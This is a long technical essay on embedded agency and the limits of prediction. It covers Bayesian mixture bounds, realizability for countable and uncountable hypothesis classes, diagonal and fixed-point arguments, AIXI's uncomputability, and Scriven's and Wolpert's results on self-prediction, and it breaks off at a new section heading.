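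Let $x$ be the observations so far, $h(x)$ the probability that hypothesis $h$ gives them, and $\pi(h)$ the prior probability of $h$. A Bayesian with a countable class predicts with a mixture, the average of all the hypotheses weighted by their prior probabilities:

$$M(x) = \sum_{g} \pi(g)\,g(x) \;\ge\; \pi(h)\,h(x)$$

The inequality holds because no term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. Taking logarithms and changing signs gives

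$$-\log_2 M(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 h(x) \;-\; \log_2 \pi(h)$$

The Bayesian's total loss is at most $-\log_2 \pi(h)$ bits more than the total loss of $h$. If $h$ has a prior probability of 1/1024, the difference is at most 10 bits, no matter how many observations there are.

The derivation assumes nothing about where the observations come from, not even that $h$ is true. Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, warns that this simple argument takes some getting used to, because the limit depends only on the initial weight of the hypothesis. For the same reason, MIRI cautions against saying that AIXI assumes a computable world. AIXI's predictions are nearly as good as those of any computable predictor, whatever the world is like.

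MIRI adds that a Bayesian will end up copying a hypothesis exactly before losing more than this limit to it. By Bayes's rule, the excess loss so far is

$$\log_2 \frac{h(x)}{M(x)} = \log_2 \frac{\pi(h \mid x)}{\pi(h)}$$

where $\pi(h \mid x)$ is the probability of $h$ after the observations. If a hypothesis has risen from 1/1024 to 1/2, the Bayesian has lost exactly 9 bits more than it has. The excess can reach 10 bits only if the hypothesis reaches a probability of 1, and from then on the Bayesian's forecasts are the same as those of the hypothesis.

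### A coin with uncountably many biases

When $\pi(h)$ is zero, the limit is infinite and guarantees nothing. That might suggest that a Bayesian with an uncountable class can't learn, but the statistician with equal credence in every possible bias of a coin is a counterexample. The probability that the statistician gives to a particular sequence of $n$ tosses with $k$ heads is

$$M(x) = \int_0^1 p^k (1-p)^{n-k}\,dp = \frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}}$$

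The statistician considers each of the $n+1$ possible numbers of heads equally likely and, for any given number of heads, all the orders in which they can fall equally likely.

In hindsight, the bias that best fits the sequence is $k/n$. Under that bias, the chance of getting exactly $k$ heads in some order is at most 1, and there are $\binom{n}{k}$ equally likely orders, so the sequence itself has a probability of at most $1/\binom{n}{k}$. This is at most $n+1$ times what the statistician gave it. The statistician's excess loss over the best bias is therefore at most

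$$\log_2(n+1)$$

For 1,000 tosses, this limit is just under 10 bits. The excess reaches the limit only if every toss lands the same way. If exactly 500 are heads, the excess is about 4.7 bits, on top of the 1,000 bits that the best bias loses. After a million tosses, the limit is still below 20 bits.

For a single hypothesis with a prior of 1/1024, the extra loss never exceeds 10 bits. The limit for the coin passes 10 bits after 1,023 tosses and then grows by about one bit each time the number of tosses doubles. Using uncountably many hypotheses therefore adds some loss, but the extra loss per toss shrinks towards zero. The forecasts are also easy to compute. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the statistician gives the next head a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which is Laplace's rule of succession.

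The statistician succeeds because the biases close to the true one together have positive probability. For a fair coin, the biases from 0.49 to 0.51 have a combined prior probability of 0.02, which adds at most about 5.6 bits to the statistician's loss. Predicting with even the worst of these biases loses on average only about 0.0003 bits per toss more than predicting with the true one, or 0.3 bits over 1,000 tosses. The statistician therefore expects to lose less than 6 bits more than someone who knows that the coin is fair.

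This reasoning partly answers MIRI's claim that an agent loses realizability because the true universe is too big for it to represent. Suppose the agent cannot store the true environment but can store an approximation that has a prior probability of $2^{-20}$ and loses on average 0.001 bits more per observation than the truth. After 10,000 observations, the agent's expected excess loss is at most 30 bits, with 20 from the prior and 10 from the approximation. The statistician can do better as the tosses accumulate, because there are always biases closer to the true one, whereas an agent with finite memory has a best approximation, whose errors keep adding to its loss.

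Countability is also a poor guide to how fast an agent can learn a class of hypotheses. *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (Ryabko, 2009) uses a more informative measure, which is the sum, over all possible sequences of $n$ observations, of the highest probability that any hypothesis in the class gives each sequence. For coins of every bias, the sum is at most $n+1$. For the class of all fixed sequences of zeros and ones, it is $2^n$. If the sum grows more slowly than exponentially, some predictor's average excess loss goes to zero on every member of the class.

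Consider the sequences that contain only zeros from some point on. This class is countable, since a finite text can specify everything before that point. A Bayesian who gives each sequence a positive weight has a finite total loss on each one. But the first $n$ symbols can be anything, so the sum is $2^n$, and after $n$ steps every predictor has lost at least $n$ bits on some member of the class. For an agent that needs good forecasts by a certain date, this countable class is much harder than the uncountable class of coins.

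### Merging of opinions

One standard replacement for positive probability is absolute continuity. Let $\mu$ be the true probability distribution over histories. It is absolutely continuous with respect to the agent's mixture $M$ if every event with positive probability under $\mu$ also has positive probability under $M$. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under this condition, the agent's forecasts converge to the true ones with probability 1, for all future events at once, however distant. This kind of convergence is called merging of opinions. According to Ryabko, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the converse in 1994.

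A positive prior probability on the true hypothesis $\mu$ is enough for merging, since $M(A) \ge \pi(\mu)\,\mu(A)$ for every event $A$, but merging can also occur without it. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias on its first toss, with every bias equally likely, and is fair on all later tosses. There are uncountably many hypotheses, each with prior probability zero, yet after one toss the agent's forecasts are exactly right. Realizability in MIRI's sense therefore fails here, but merging still occurs.

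For a coin whose unknown bias is the same on every toss, absolute continuity fails. Under a bias of 0.3, the long-run share of heads is certain to be exactly 30%. The statistician with the uniform prior gives this event probability zero, both at the start and after a million tosses. A different prior could fix this for 30%, but not for every bias. Events with different long-run shares exclude one another, so only countably many of them can have positive probability, by the same counting argument that limited the hypotheses. Therefore, no predictor can merge with the truth for every bias.

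The statistician's forecasts for the next toss, the next ten or the next hundred still converge to the true probabilities. Kalai and Lehrer called this weak merging. It requires good forecasts only over a limited horizon, so it is enough for an agent whose plans have a fixed length. An agent that bets on the long-run share of heads needs the stronger kind of merging.

### When being close to the truth is not enough

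The coin example has the advantage that the true bias lies in the prior's support, which means that every interval around it has positive probability. This condition is too weak to define realizability for uncountable classes in general, because a truth can lie in the support without the agent ever learning it.

A small example from Ryabko's paper shows how. Each hypothesis predicts $k$ zeros followed by ones forever. The true sequence is all zeros, which is outside the class but in its support, because hypotheses with large enough $k$ match it to any given length. Suppose hypothesis $k$ has prior weight $2^{-k}$. After $n$ zeros, the hypotheses with $k \ge n$ remain, and the one that predicts a one next has half of the remaining probability. The agent therefore gives a one probability 1/2 at every step after the first. After 1,000 zeros, it has lost 999 bits.

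The same class causes no trouble if the weights shrink more slowly. With weights of $1/(k(k+1))$, the probability of a one after $n$ zeros is $1/(n+1)$, and the total loss after 1,000 zeros is about 10 bits. Both priors have the same support and give the true sequence a probability of zero. They differ only in how much weight they leave for hypotheses that have not yet failed.

David Freedman showed in 1963 that support is enough when the observations are independent and have finitely many possible outcomes, as with coins and dice, but not when the possible outcomes are infinite in number. In his counterexample, the true distribution makes each whole number three quarters as likely as the one before. The prior's support contains this distribution, but a Bayesian who starts from that prior becomes sure of another, in which each number is only a quarter as likely as the one before. In 1965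 he proved that most pairs of a true distribution and a prior lead to failure, in a topological sense of "most". Persi Diaconis and Freedman found in 1986 that the problem also affects a standard statistical task, estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution of unknown shape. With a prior that looks reasonable, the estimate can swing between two wrong values for ever.

These results are consistent with Joseph Doob's theorem that, under mild conditions, a Bayesian learns the truth with probability 1. That probability is the Bayesian's own prior probability, so the theorem allows failure on any set of truths with prior probability zero. In an uncountable class, such a set can be very large. Ryabko argues that guarantees of this kind are hard to interpret unless the prior is a natural one for the problem.

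In 1965, Lorraine Schwartz gave a condition that guarantees learning from independent observations. For any distance, however small, the prior must give positive probability to the set of hypotheses whose average loss per observation is within that distance of the truth's. The uniform prior on coins meets this condition. The example with the zeros lies outside Schwartz's setting, but no hypothesis in it is close to the truth by this measure, because each one eventually predicts a one with certainty and is wrong.

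### Countable mixtures are enough for prediction

Learning the coin's bias doesn't require an uncountable class. The fractions between 0 and 1 are countable, and a mixture that gives each fractional bias some positive weight will learn a coin of any bias. A bias of $1/\sqrt{2}$ is not a fraction, so it has no weight, but there are fractions as close to it as one likes. Compared with predicting from the true bias, the mixture's expected log loss is higher by at most a fixed amount, set by the weight of a nearby fraction, plus a small amount per toss for the difference between that fraction and the true bias.

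Ryabko proved that this holds far more generally. For any class of laws for sequences of observations, if any predictor succeeds on every member of the class, then so does a mixture of countably many members. The class can be uncountable, the observations can be dependent, and the members need not have a convenient numerical parametrization. The mixture succeeds on every member, not just almost every member, including those to which it gives no weight.

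The theorem requires the observations to come from a finite set of symbols. It covers two definitions of success. The first is merging in the strong sense, for which any positive weights work. The second is that the expected average loss per observation converges to that of the true law, which requires suitable weights. The theorem also assumes that the predictor only observes and doesn't influence what it sees. Ryabko left open whether the result holds for agents whose actions change what they observe, which include all embedded agents.

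For strong merging, the proof uses the same counting idea as before. Suppose a predictor $\rho$ succeeds on the whole class. Then each member has a set of histories that is certain to contain the outcome if that member is true, and that has positive probability under $\rho$. The proof picks a member whose set has nearly the highest probability under $\rho$, then another whose set adds nearly as much new probability as possible, and so on. The total probability is 1, so these gains shrink towards zero. After countably many choices, no other member's set can add any probability, and a mixture of the chosen members merges with every member of the class.

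Ryabko's later book contains a stronger result for finite times. For any class and any rival predictor, there is a countable mixture whose expected loss on every member of the class exceeds the rival's by at most about $8\log_2 n$ bits after $n$ observations, plus smaller terms. For 1,000 observations, the main term is about 80 bits. The result proves that such a mixture exists but gives no general procedure for finding it.

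For prediction, replacing a countable class of hypotheses with an uncountable one gains the agent very little. A countable mixture can handle any class that some predictor can handle, and a continuous prior won't help with a class that no predictor can handle. No predictor can handle the class of all possible sequences, because for any predictor one can construct a sequence on which it fails.

### When an uncountable class does harm

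Ryabko's theorem assumes that the true law is in the class. An agent that can't assume this may still be able to predict nearly as well as the best hypothesis it has. For a countable class, the bound of $-\log_2 \pi(h)$ bits ensures that it will. For an uncountable class, Ryabko proved that the agent can predict much worse than its best hypothesis, whatever prior it uses.

In his example, the symbols are 0, 1 and 2. There is one hypothesis for each infinite sequence that contains no 2s and in which the share of 1s converges to 11% at a certain rate. As long as the observations match its sequence, the hypothesis gives a 1 a probability of 11% and a 0 a probability of 89%. After the first mismatch, it predicts 2s forever.

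Each hypothesis loses about half a bit per symbol on its own sequence. A Bayesian who mixes these hypotheses also loses that half bit, and loses about another half bit per symbol working out which hypothesis fits the data, since about $2^{n/2}$ different beginnings of length $n$ are typical. After 1,000 symbols, the Bayesian has typically lost about 1,000 bits, which is no better than guessing between 0 and 1 at random, while the best hypothesis has lost about 500. A coin with an 11% chance of a 1 would match the best hypothesis on all of these sequences, but it isn't in the class. A predictor built from that coin and a few simple additions does nearly as well as the best hypothesis on any data.

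Such an example requires an uncountable class, because the bound rules it out for countable ones. Countability therefore supports the one guarantee that MIRI says a Bayesian keeps without realizability. Ryabko concludes that, in practice, it is better to choose a class large enough to contain the true process, even if nobody can then predict it very well, than to choose a smaller one and hope to match its best member. If MIRI is right, an embedded agent may be unable to choose a class that contains the true process.

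### Is countability a choice?

An agent that has to write down each of its hypotheses can have only countably many, because equations and English sentences, like programs, are finite texts. Pruss (2019), in *Regularity*, uses this to argue that uncountable spaces are less of a problem for Bayesians than they seem. Apart from some set-theoretic complications in very rich languages, a fixed language can describe only countably many events, so a Bayesian needs probabilities only for the events it can describe.

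Pruss proves that some prior gives a positive probability to every possible event that can be described. He lists these events as $u_1, u_2, u_3, \ldots$, chooses one point from each, and gives the point from $u_n$ a weight of $2^{-n}$. For the coin, "the bias is exactly one third" and "the bias is between 0.7 and 0.71" both get a positive probability. A bias that no text can single out may have a probability of zero, but every describable interval around it has a positive probability, so the bias lies in the support and the agent can learn it. However, the proof doesn't provide a way to compute the weights, or even to tell which descriptions are of possible events.

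Still, an agent can reason about hypotheses that it can't name. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* explains how, using computable analysis, the study of which operations on real numbers a machine can carry out. There are only countably many programs, so most real numbers have no program that computes them. But a machine can work with any real number that it receives as an endless stream of increasingly accurate approximations, as long as it needs only a finite part of the stream for each part of its answer. This works because there are only countably many intervals with fractions as endpoints, and the ones that contain a given real number are enough to identify it. The uniform prior on coins can be stated in a short text, and a simple program computes its forecasts. An agent can state only countably many priors, because each statement must be finite, but each of those priors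 may cover uncountably many hypotheses.

Lopez-Wild offers this approach as a compromise in a dispute about standards of rationality. Jennifer Carr defends ideal standards, arguing that any decision about which human limitations excuse a failure is a matter of convention. David Thorstad replies that an agent's fixed cognitive architecture provides a principled way to decide. Lopez-Wild's standard requires only that some program could carry out the agent's reasoning, with no limit on time or memory. It is the same for every agent, and anything it rules out is also impossible for people and for real computers. But a bounded agent can't use the standard to determine which of the remaining tasks it can do.

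Lopez-Wild's main theorem concerns an apparent way to avoid uneven priors. A prior over an infinite list of hypotheses can't treat them all equally, because the weights must add up to 1 and equal weights add up to either zero or infinity. The statistician Bruno de Finetti thought that a fair lottery over all the whole numbers should be possible. He rejected countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of exclusive events is the sum of their separate probabilities, and required probabilities to add up this way only for finite lists. Each ticket could then have probability zero while the whole set had probability 1.

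According to the theorem, no program can compute such probabilities. Suppose a machine learns about a set of tickets bit by bit, and so far knows only that it contains tickets 1 to 1,000. The set's probability is 1 if it contains every ticket and 0 if it contains only those thousand. The machine has to give a first approximation at some point, and further information could prove any answer wrong.

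The result depends on how the machine receives its sets. If each set came with a finite label, such as "all the tickets except 5 and 9", a trivial program could answer 0 for every finite set and 1 for every set missing only finitely many tickets. Lopez-Wild acknowledges that the proof relies on a choice about which sets count as close, and defends that choice as standard.

Even with a computable prior, an agent may be unable to update it. Lopez-Wild cites a proof by Nathanael Ackerman, Cameron Freer and Daniel Roy that conditional probabilities are not always computable. The problem can arise when the observation, such as an exact reading on a continuous scale, has a probability of zero. It doesn't affect the coin, because every finite record of tosses has a positive probability, so the statistician can update by dividing one computable number by another.

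## Would unlimited computing power remove the self-reference problem?

Demski and Garrabrant describe a road whose builders disprove any map of it. The example involves neither a large memory nor a prior. Suppose the mapmaker writes down a forecast $p$, where 0 means the road will go left and 1 means it will go right. The builders read the forecast and follow some rule $r$, so the road takes route $r(p)$. The forecast is accurate if $r(p) = p$, that is, if $p$ is a fixed point of $r$.

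With two routes, the builders have only four possible rules:

| Builders' rule | If the map shows left | If the map shows right | Accurate maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go left | Left | Left | Left |
| Always go right | Right | Right | Right |
| Follow the map | Left | Right | Both |
| Contradict the map | Right | Left | None |

A predictor who knows that the builders follow one of the first three rules can draw an accurate map at once. Under the fourth rule, no map can be accurate, because the road will take whichever route the map doesn't show. The predictor already knows this and isn't missing any other information, so a faster computer wouldn't help. MIRI compares this to the liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is not true", which is true exactly when it isn't.

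A forecast can influence events and still be right. For example, a prediction that a bank will fail may cause the failure. But many rules for responding to a forecast have no fixed point, meaning that no forecast would come true under them. With $k$ routes, there are $k^k$ possible rules for choosing a route based on the one the map predicts, and $(k-1)^k$ of them never match the map. That is 8 of 27 rules for three routes, and the share approaches $1/e$, or about 37%, as the number of routes grows.

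### Cantor's argument for sets of any size

The predictor may fail because it considers too few hypotheses. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal take turns drawing the map, and each has privately written a forecast for all three turns. Whoever draws the map shows their own forecast for that turn, and the builders do the opposite, so each person's forecast is wrong for the turn when they draw.

| | Ann's turn | Ben's turn | Cal's turn |
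|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's forecast | **Right** | Left | Right |
| Ben's forecast | Left | **Right** | Right |
| Cal's forecast | Left | Left | **Left** |
| The road | Left | Left | Right |

Each person is right about the other two turns but wrong about their own, because the road reverses the bold entries on the diagonal. A fourth person, Dee, could write down what the road does on these three turns, but Dee would then have a turn too and would be wrong about it.

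The general proof is just as short. Let $A$ be any set, and assign to each member $a$ a yes-or-no function $f_a$ on $A$, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Define a new function by

$$g(a) = 1 - f_a(a)$$

If $g$ were the function assigned to some member $c$, then $f_c(c)$ would equal $g(c)$, which is $1 - f_c(c)$. No yes-or-no answer equals its own opposite, so $g$ is not assigned to any member.

The proof doesn't require listing the members of $A$, so $A$ can be uncountable, and the functions don't have to be computable. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* states the theorem for every set and reprints a proof by Georg Cantor, who discovered the theorem. Cantor's example is the uncountable set of real numbers from 0 to 1. The diagonal argument therefore still applies when an uncountable class replaces a countable one.

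Countability matters if the builders can't see the map. Suppose they choose a route for each day in advance and want every predictor to be wrong at least once. If the predictors form a countable list and the builders know how each one works, the builders can contradict the first predictor on day 1, the second on day 2, and so on. Yanofsky proves a version of the theorem in which the days can be assigned in any way that gives every predictor at least one. He also asks whether self-reference really plays a role in such arguments. The builders can't do the same to the uncountable class of all possible sequences of forecasts, because one of those sequences matches their choices. Builders who can read the map don't need a list, because they only have to contradict whoever is drawing it.

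### Lawvere's fixed-point theorem

In 1969, F. William Lawvere found a theorem that covers many diagonal arguments. In Yanofsky's simplified version, $T$ is a set of items, $Y$ is a set of possible answers, and $f(s,t)$ is item $t$'s answer about item $s$. If every function from $T$ to $Y$ matches the answers of some item, then every function $\alpha$ from $Y$ to $Y$ has a fixed point.

To prove it, take any $\alpha$ and define $g(s) = \alpha(f(s,s))$. By assumption, some item $t$ gives exactly the answers $g$, so $f(s,t) = g(s)$ for every $s$. When $s$ is $t$ itself, this becomes

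$$f(t,t) = \alpha(f(t,t))$$

so $f(t,t)$ is a fixed point of $\alpha$.

If the only answers are "left" and "right", swapping them has no fixed point. The assumption must then be false, so some pattern of answers is given by no item, which is Cantor's theorem. Adding a third answer doesn't help, because every set with two or more members has a function to itself without a fixed point. Yanofsky illustrates this with the liar paradox. A common reply is that the liar sentence is meaningless, neither true nor false, but this reply fails for a sentence that calls itself "false or meaningless". A mapmaker could avoid error by leaving the map blank, but the map would then not show where the road will go.

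McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, lists other results that follow from Lawvere's theorem, including the existence of programs that print their own source code and the proof that no program can decide which programs halt. The same mathematics therefore explains why an agent can contain its own description and why it can't always predict its own behaviour. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a programmer can write a program that runs itself and outputs the opposite of the result. This program causes no contradiction because it never halts, and for programs, giving no answer is a fixed point of "do the opposite". A contradiction arises only if the predictor must always give an answer.

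Lawvere stated his theorem for categories that allow only one kind of function, such as continuous or computable functions. A diagonal argument works in such a category only if the function that reverses the answers is also of that kind.

### Why AIXI is outside its own hypothesis class

The contrarian builders also have a counterpart in the theory of AIXI, the ideal agent with a prior over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, use this counterpart to prove that no program can compute AIXI's choices. If a program could, a second program could serve as an environment that runs the first and compares its output with what the agent actually does. This environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first acts differently.

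This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it a positive prior probability, say 1/1000. When AIXI plays in it, it receives no reward. Hutter had already proved that AIXI's estimate of its own future reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, approaches the true value, which here is 0, so the estimate must eventually fall below 1/1000. But the environment has predicted every reward so far with certainty, so Bayes's rule never reduces its probability below 1/1000. In this environment any other action would earn the full reward from then on, so AIXI must value such an action at 1/1000 or more. AIXI takes the action it values most, so it would have to deviate, which contradicts the assumption that it acts as AIXI would.

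Leike and Hutter also work out how far AIXI is from being computable. They use the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems by the oracles needed to solve them. Level 1 contains what ordinary programs can compute. Level 2 contains what programs can compute with an oracle that decides which ordinary programs halt. Level 3 requires an oracle for the halting of level-2 machines, and so on. Level 2 is also the level of limit-computable problems, for which an ordinary program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer. These are the lowest levels at which Leike and Hutter place each agent:

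| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within a fixed margin of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI with discounted future rewards, original definition | Level 4 | Level 3 |
| AIXI with discounted future rewards, revised definition | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| An agent that knows its computable environment | Level 2 | Level 1 |

Exact optimality requires an extra level because of ties. If two actions seem equally good, more computing may reveal a tiny difference, but if they are exactly equal, no finite amount of computing will confirm it. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best can ignore ties. The original definition of AIXI is harder still because it counts rewards only in futures that continue for ever. Some programs in AIXI's class eventually stop producing observations, so the agent must work out which futures continue. The revised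 definition counts every reward the agent receives.

According to Leike and Hutter, an ideal agent should be at level 2 or below, because an ordinary computer can't approximate anything higher. Only approximate versions of AIXI meet this standard, and even those can miss it for some choices of universal computer if they use the original formula and discounted rewards. An agent that already knows its computable environment can come within any given margin of the best result without an oracle. AIXI is therefore uncomputable because it has to weigh all the possible environments.

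AIXI's absence from its own class would matter little if it only had to predict how its environment responds to its actions. Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI, a variant that applies one universal prior to its actions and observations as a single sequence. They test the prior on a simple environment in which each observation copies the action before it. Ordinary AIXI learns this easily, but there is a sequence of actions for which joint AIXI's prior never becomes reliably certain that the next observation will be a copy. No program can generate this sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose it. As a partial solution, they rescale the prior to remove the probability it assigns to histories that stop. Joint AIXI's forecasts then converge to the truth in every deterministic environment in its class, whatever actions it takes.

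### Oracles and infinite computations

Making AIXI's hypotheses stronger would not remove the self-reference problem, even if the problem is that they are weaker than AIXI itself. Suppose they include every environment that a program with a halting oracle can generate. Some of these environments can simulate the level-2 versions of AIXI. But the new class needs a new ideal agent, and Leike and Hutter's proof applies to that agent as well. The proof requires only that the agent make definite choices, learn to predict the consequences of its own behaviour, and give its adversary positive probability. An agent that meets the first two conditions must therefore leave its adversary out of its class, whatever oracles the environments in the class can use.

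Halting oracles have the same problem. Suppose a machine could decide which machines of its own kind halt. Then another machine of that kind could take a program $p$ and check whether $p$ halts when given its own text. It would run forever if the answer is yes and stop if the answer is no. Given its own text, this new machine would halt exactly when it doesn't halt, which is a contradiction. So no machine can decide halting for all machines of its own kind, which is why halting oracles come in levels.

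A machine could also run for infinitely many steps. Hamkins and Lewis, in *Infinite Time Turing Machines*, describe a machine that completes steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, and then continues past all of them. At the first stage after these steps, called a limit stage, its reading head returns to the start of the tape. Each cell keeps its value if that value eventually stopped changing, and otherwise contains a 1. The machine then takes infinitely many more steps to reach the next limit stage.

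An infinite-time machine can decide whether an ordinary program halts by simulating it. If the simulation hasn't finished by the first infinite stage, the program never halts. Hamkins and Lewis show that these machines can decide the truth of every statement of arithmetic. This covers every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, so they could compute even the most demanding version of AIXI.

Infinite-time machines nevertheless can't decide which infinite-time machines halt, as Hamkins and Lewis prove with the same contrarian program. Allowing uncountably many steps adds nothing, because every infinite-time computation either stops or begins to repeat itself after countably many. According to Hamkins's later survey, ordinary programs have essentially one halting problem, but infinite-time machines have two of different difficulty. One concerns programs that start with a blank input, and the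 other concerns programs given an arbitrary infinite string. Adding an oracle for either problem makes the machines strictly more powerful, and the second oracle adds much more power than the first. With either oracle, the machines have a new halting problem that they can't solve.

### The same problem with limited time

The diagonal argument also works for predictors with a time limit. If a predictor always answers within a million steps, an environment containing a copy of it can run the copy and do the opposite of what it predicts in just over a million steps. The predictor is wrong about this environment, although a predictor with two million steps could be right.

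Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns turned this observation into the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. Roughly, more time always lets a computer solve more problems. For any reasonable time limit $t$, some yes-or-no problem is solvable in slightly more than $t \log t$ steps but not in $t$ steps. The correct answer to that problem, for each program limited to $t$ steps, is the opposite of what the program answers when given its own text. The factor $\log t$ covers the extra steps needed to simulate an arbitrary program. For example, a program allowed $n^3$ steps on an input of length $n$ can give the opposite answer to every program limited to $n^2$ steps in this way.

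Hamkins and Lewis prove a version for infinite computations. At any stage $\alpha$ that has no step immediately before it, no machine can decide in fewer than $\alpha$ steps which computations finish in fewer than $\alpha$ steps. For many such stages, including the first infinite one, a machine can decide the question at step $\alpha$. The contrarian needs only slightly more running time than the predictor, whatever the predictor's limit.

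The predictor can also have the advantage. If an environment runs for a million steps and can't see the forecast, a predictor with enough time to simulate those steps will get it right. This is why AIXI is safe from computable environments, none of which can simulate it. An embedded agent can't count on the same protection, because its environment includes the agent and so, as a whole, performs at least as much computation as the agent. Whether any other part of the environment can match the agent depends on the particular world.

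### Reading a forecast and working it out

Computing power matters much less if the environment can read the forecast instead of having to work it out, as the builders can by looking at the map. A single electrical component can make a lamp turn on when a computer displays "off" and turn off when it displays "on", so the computer's displayed forecast of the lamp will be wrong however powerful the computer is.

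AIXI can still soon learn how such a lamp behaves if the display shows one of AIXI's actions, because "the lamp does the opposite of what I display" is a very short program. AIXI can then accurately forecast that the lamp will turn on if it displays "off" and turn off if it displays "on". It doesn't need to believe what it displays to make these conditional forecasts. It lacks only an unconditional forecast of the lamp, which would also require it to predict its own next action.

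Conditional forecasts are enough for a dualistic agent, which chooses its actions and predicts only the responses. An agent that models itself as part of the world also needs beliefs about what it will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds its theory around agents that predict their own actions together with their observations. It keeps the truth within the agents' hypothesis class by using reflective oracles, which randomise where a definite answer would be contradictory. An embedded agent's beliefs are also physical states of the world, so something else might read them or run a copy of the process that produces them. If the environment contradicts only the prediction an agent displays, the agent's actual belief can still be true. But if the environment learns the actual belief before the event and brings about the opposite, a definite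 yes-or-no belief will be false.

### Scriven's avoider

Philosophers made this argument about people and machines long before the literature on embedded agency. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no calculating machine could predict all of its own future states, even in a world governed by classical physics. One of his reasons was that giving a machine complete information about itself changes the state the information describes.

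Michael Scriven took the argument further in 1965. He imagined a predictor who tries to forecast the choice of an avoider, whose only aim is to make the forecast wrong. Even if the predictor keeps the forecast secret, an avoider with the same data, laws and ability to calculate can work it out and then do something else. Scriven concluded that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, even if they are fully determined.

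David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed that the predictor and the avoider could both finish their calculations. The amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Suppose each simulates the other step by step, and the predictor has time for $p$ steps and the avoider for $a$. The predictor can finish only if $p > a$, and the avoider only if $a > p$. For every avoider there could be a predictor with enough time, and vice versa, but Scriven's argument requires a single pair in which both have enough time, and no values of $p$ and $a$ satisfy both conditions.

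Their reply does not depend on how large the numbers are. Unlimited time would not let both sides finish. MIRI notes that if two agents each run the other's program to see what it will do, they end up in an infinite loop. With equal finite limits, both run out of time. Neither case shows that a choice is unpredictable to a predictor with more time than the avoider.

The reply fails against an avoider who reads the forecast, because reading takes almost no calculation. Stefaan Cuypers and Stefan Rummens examined this case in 2010. They argued that an observer outside a deterministic universe could in principle predict everything that happens in it. A predictor inside the universe can't always do so, because its predictions are physical events that can affect what it is trying to predict. They presented this as a limit on prediction within a deterministic world, but not as evidence for free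 will.

Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position and motion of every particle and could calculate the whole future from them. In 2019, Jenann Ismael considered what would happen if such an intelligence had to reveal its forecast to a device built to do the opposite. The device is easy to build. The laws and the past may fix what it does, but that doesn't guarantee that anything inside the world can correctly announce it in advance. If the device works, the intelligence cannot both reveal its forecast in time and be right.

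The amount of calculation is therefore decisive in Scriven's original case but hardly matters in Ismael's. The difference is whether the forecast reaches the avoider before the avoider acts. If the forecast arrives too late, or the avoider can't change course, the predictor can be right. An agent can also be right about anything that doesn't respond to its forecasts, such as an eclipse. Like the argument from storage, the contrarian argument proves that no agent can be right in every possible world. It doesn't prove that an agent is wrong about the world it lives in, unless that world contains something that learns the agent's forecast in time and acts against it.

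### Wolpert's inference devices

The physicist David Wolpert gave a version of the argument that needs neither the timing nor the contrarian. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) describes observation, prediction and memory with the same mathematics. Let $U$ be the set of all complete histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device is a pair of functions on $U$. For each history $u$, the setup $X(u)$ is the device's configuration, including the question someone asked it, and the conclusion $Y(u)$ is the device's answer, 1 for yes and $-1$ for no.

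A device infers a quantity $\Gamma$ if, for each question of the form "Does $\Gamma$ have this value?", there is a setup that guarantees a correct answer in every history containing that setup.

Wolpert proves that every device fails to infer some yes-or-no quantity. Suppose a device answers by turning on its lamp for yes and leaving it dark for no, and someone asks whether the lamp will be dark. Either answer is wrong, because turning the lamp on means "yes, it will be dark" and leaving it dark means "no, it won't." If $Y$ is the device's answer, with $1$ for yes and $-1$ for no, the quantity it must infer is $-Y$. A correct answer would require $Y = -Y$, which neither value satisfies.

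This proof doesn't restrict how the device works. Wolpert points out that the result would apply even to oracles, if the universe contained any. It holds however long the device runs, and even if its program already contains the correct answer. It also holds whether the answer comes before or after the event, since time doesn't appear in the definition. Wolpert therefore applies the same theorem to memory and observation, and concludes that no general-purpose recording device or measuring instrument can be infallible. He also extends the framework to prove limits on devices that control things. His later review, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), presents the proofs as extensions of the paradox of Epimenides, the Cretan who said that all Cretans are liars.

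The question doesn't have to mention the lamp. In a deterministic universe, each possible state at noon in which the lamp is on leads to exactly one state a century later. If $H$ is the set of all those later states, then asking at noon whether the universe will be outside $H$ in a century is the same as asking whether the lamp is off now. So the device can't be sure of answering correctly, even though the question appears to be about the distant future. Wolpert says that "in a limited sense" this proves Laplace wrong.

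Wolpert's theorem applies to every device in every universe, but the fact it proves unpredictable may be trivial, such as whether a lamp is on. A contrarian is needed to link the device's answer to something that matters, such as the route of a road. Wolpert also rejects an earlier claim that a prediction can never account for the effect of someone learning it. Control engineers routinely calculate such effects, and the calculation succeeds whenever at least one forecast would still be true after someone learned it.

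He acknowledges that these limits often don't matter in practice, because people usually want a device for a particular set of questions. He proves that for any single quantity with at least two possible values, some device infers it. But a device in his framework is only a pair of functions, so the proof doesn't show that anyone could build that device. A second device could correctly report whether the first one's lamp is on, just as Ann was right about Ben's and Cal's turns.

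## Can an agent be in its own hypothesis class if it may randomise?

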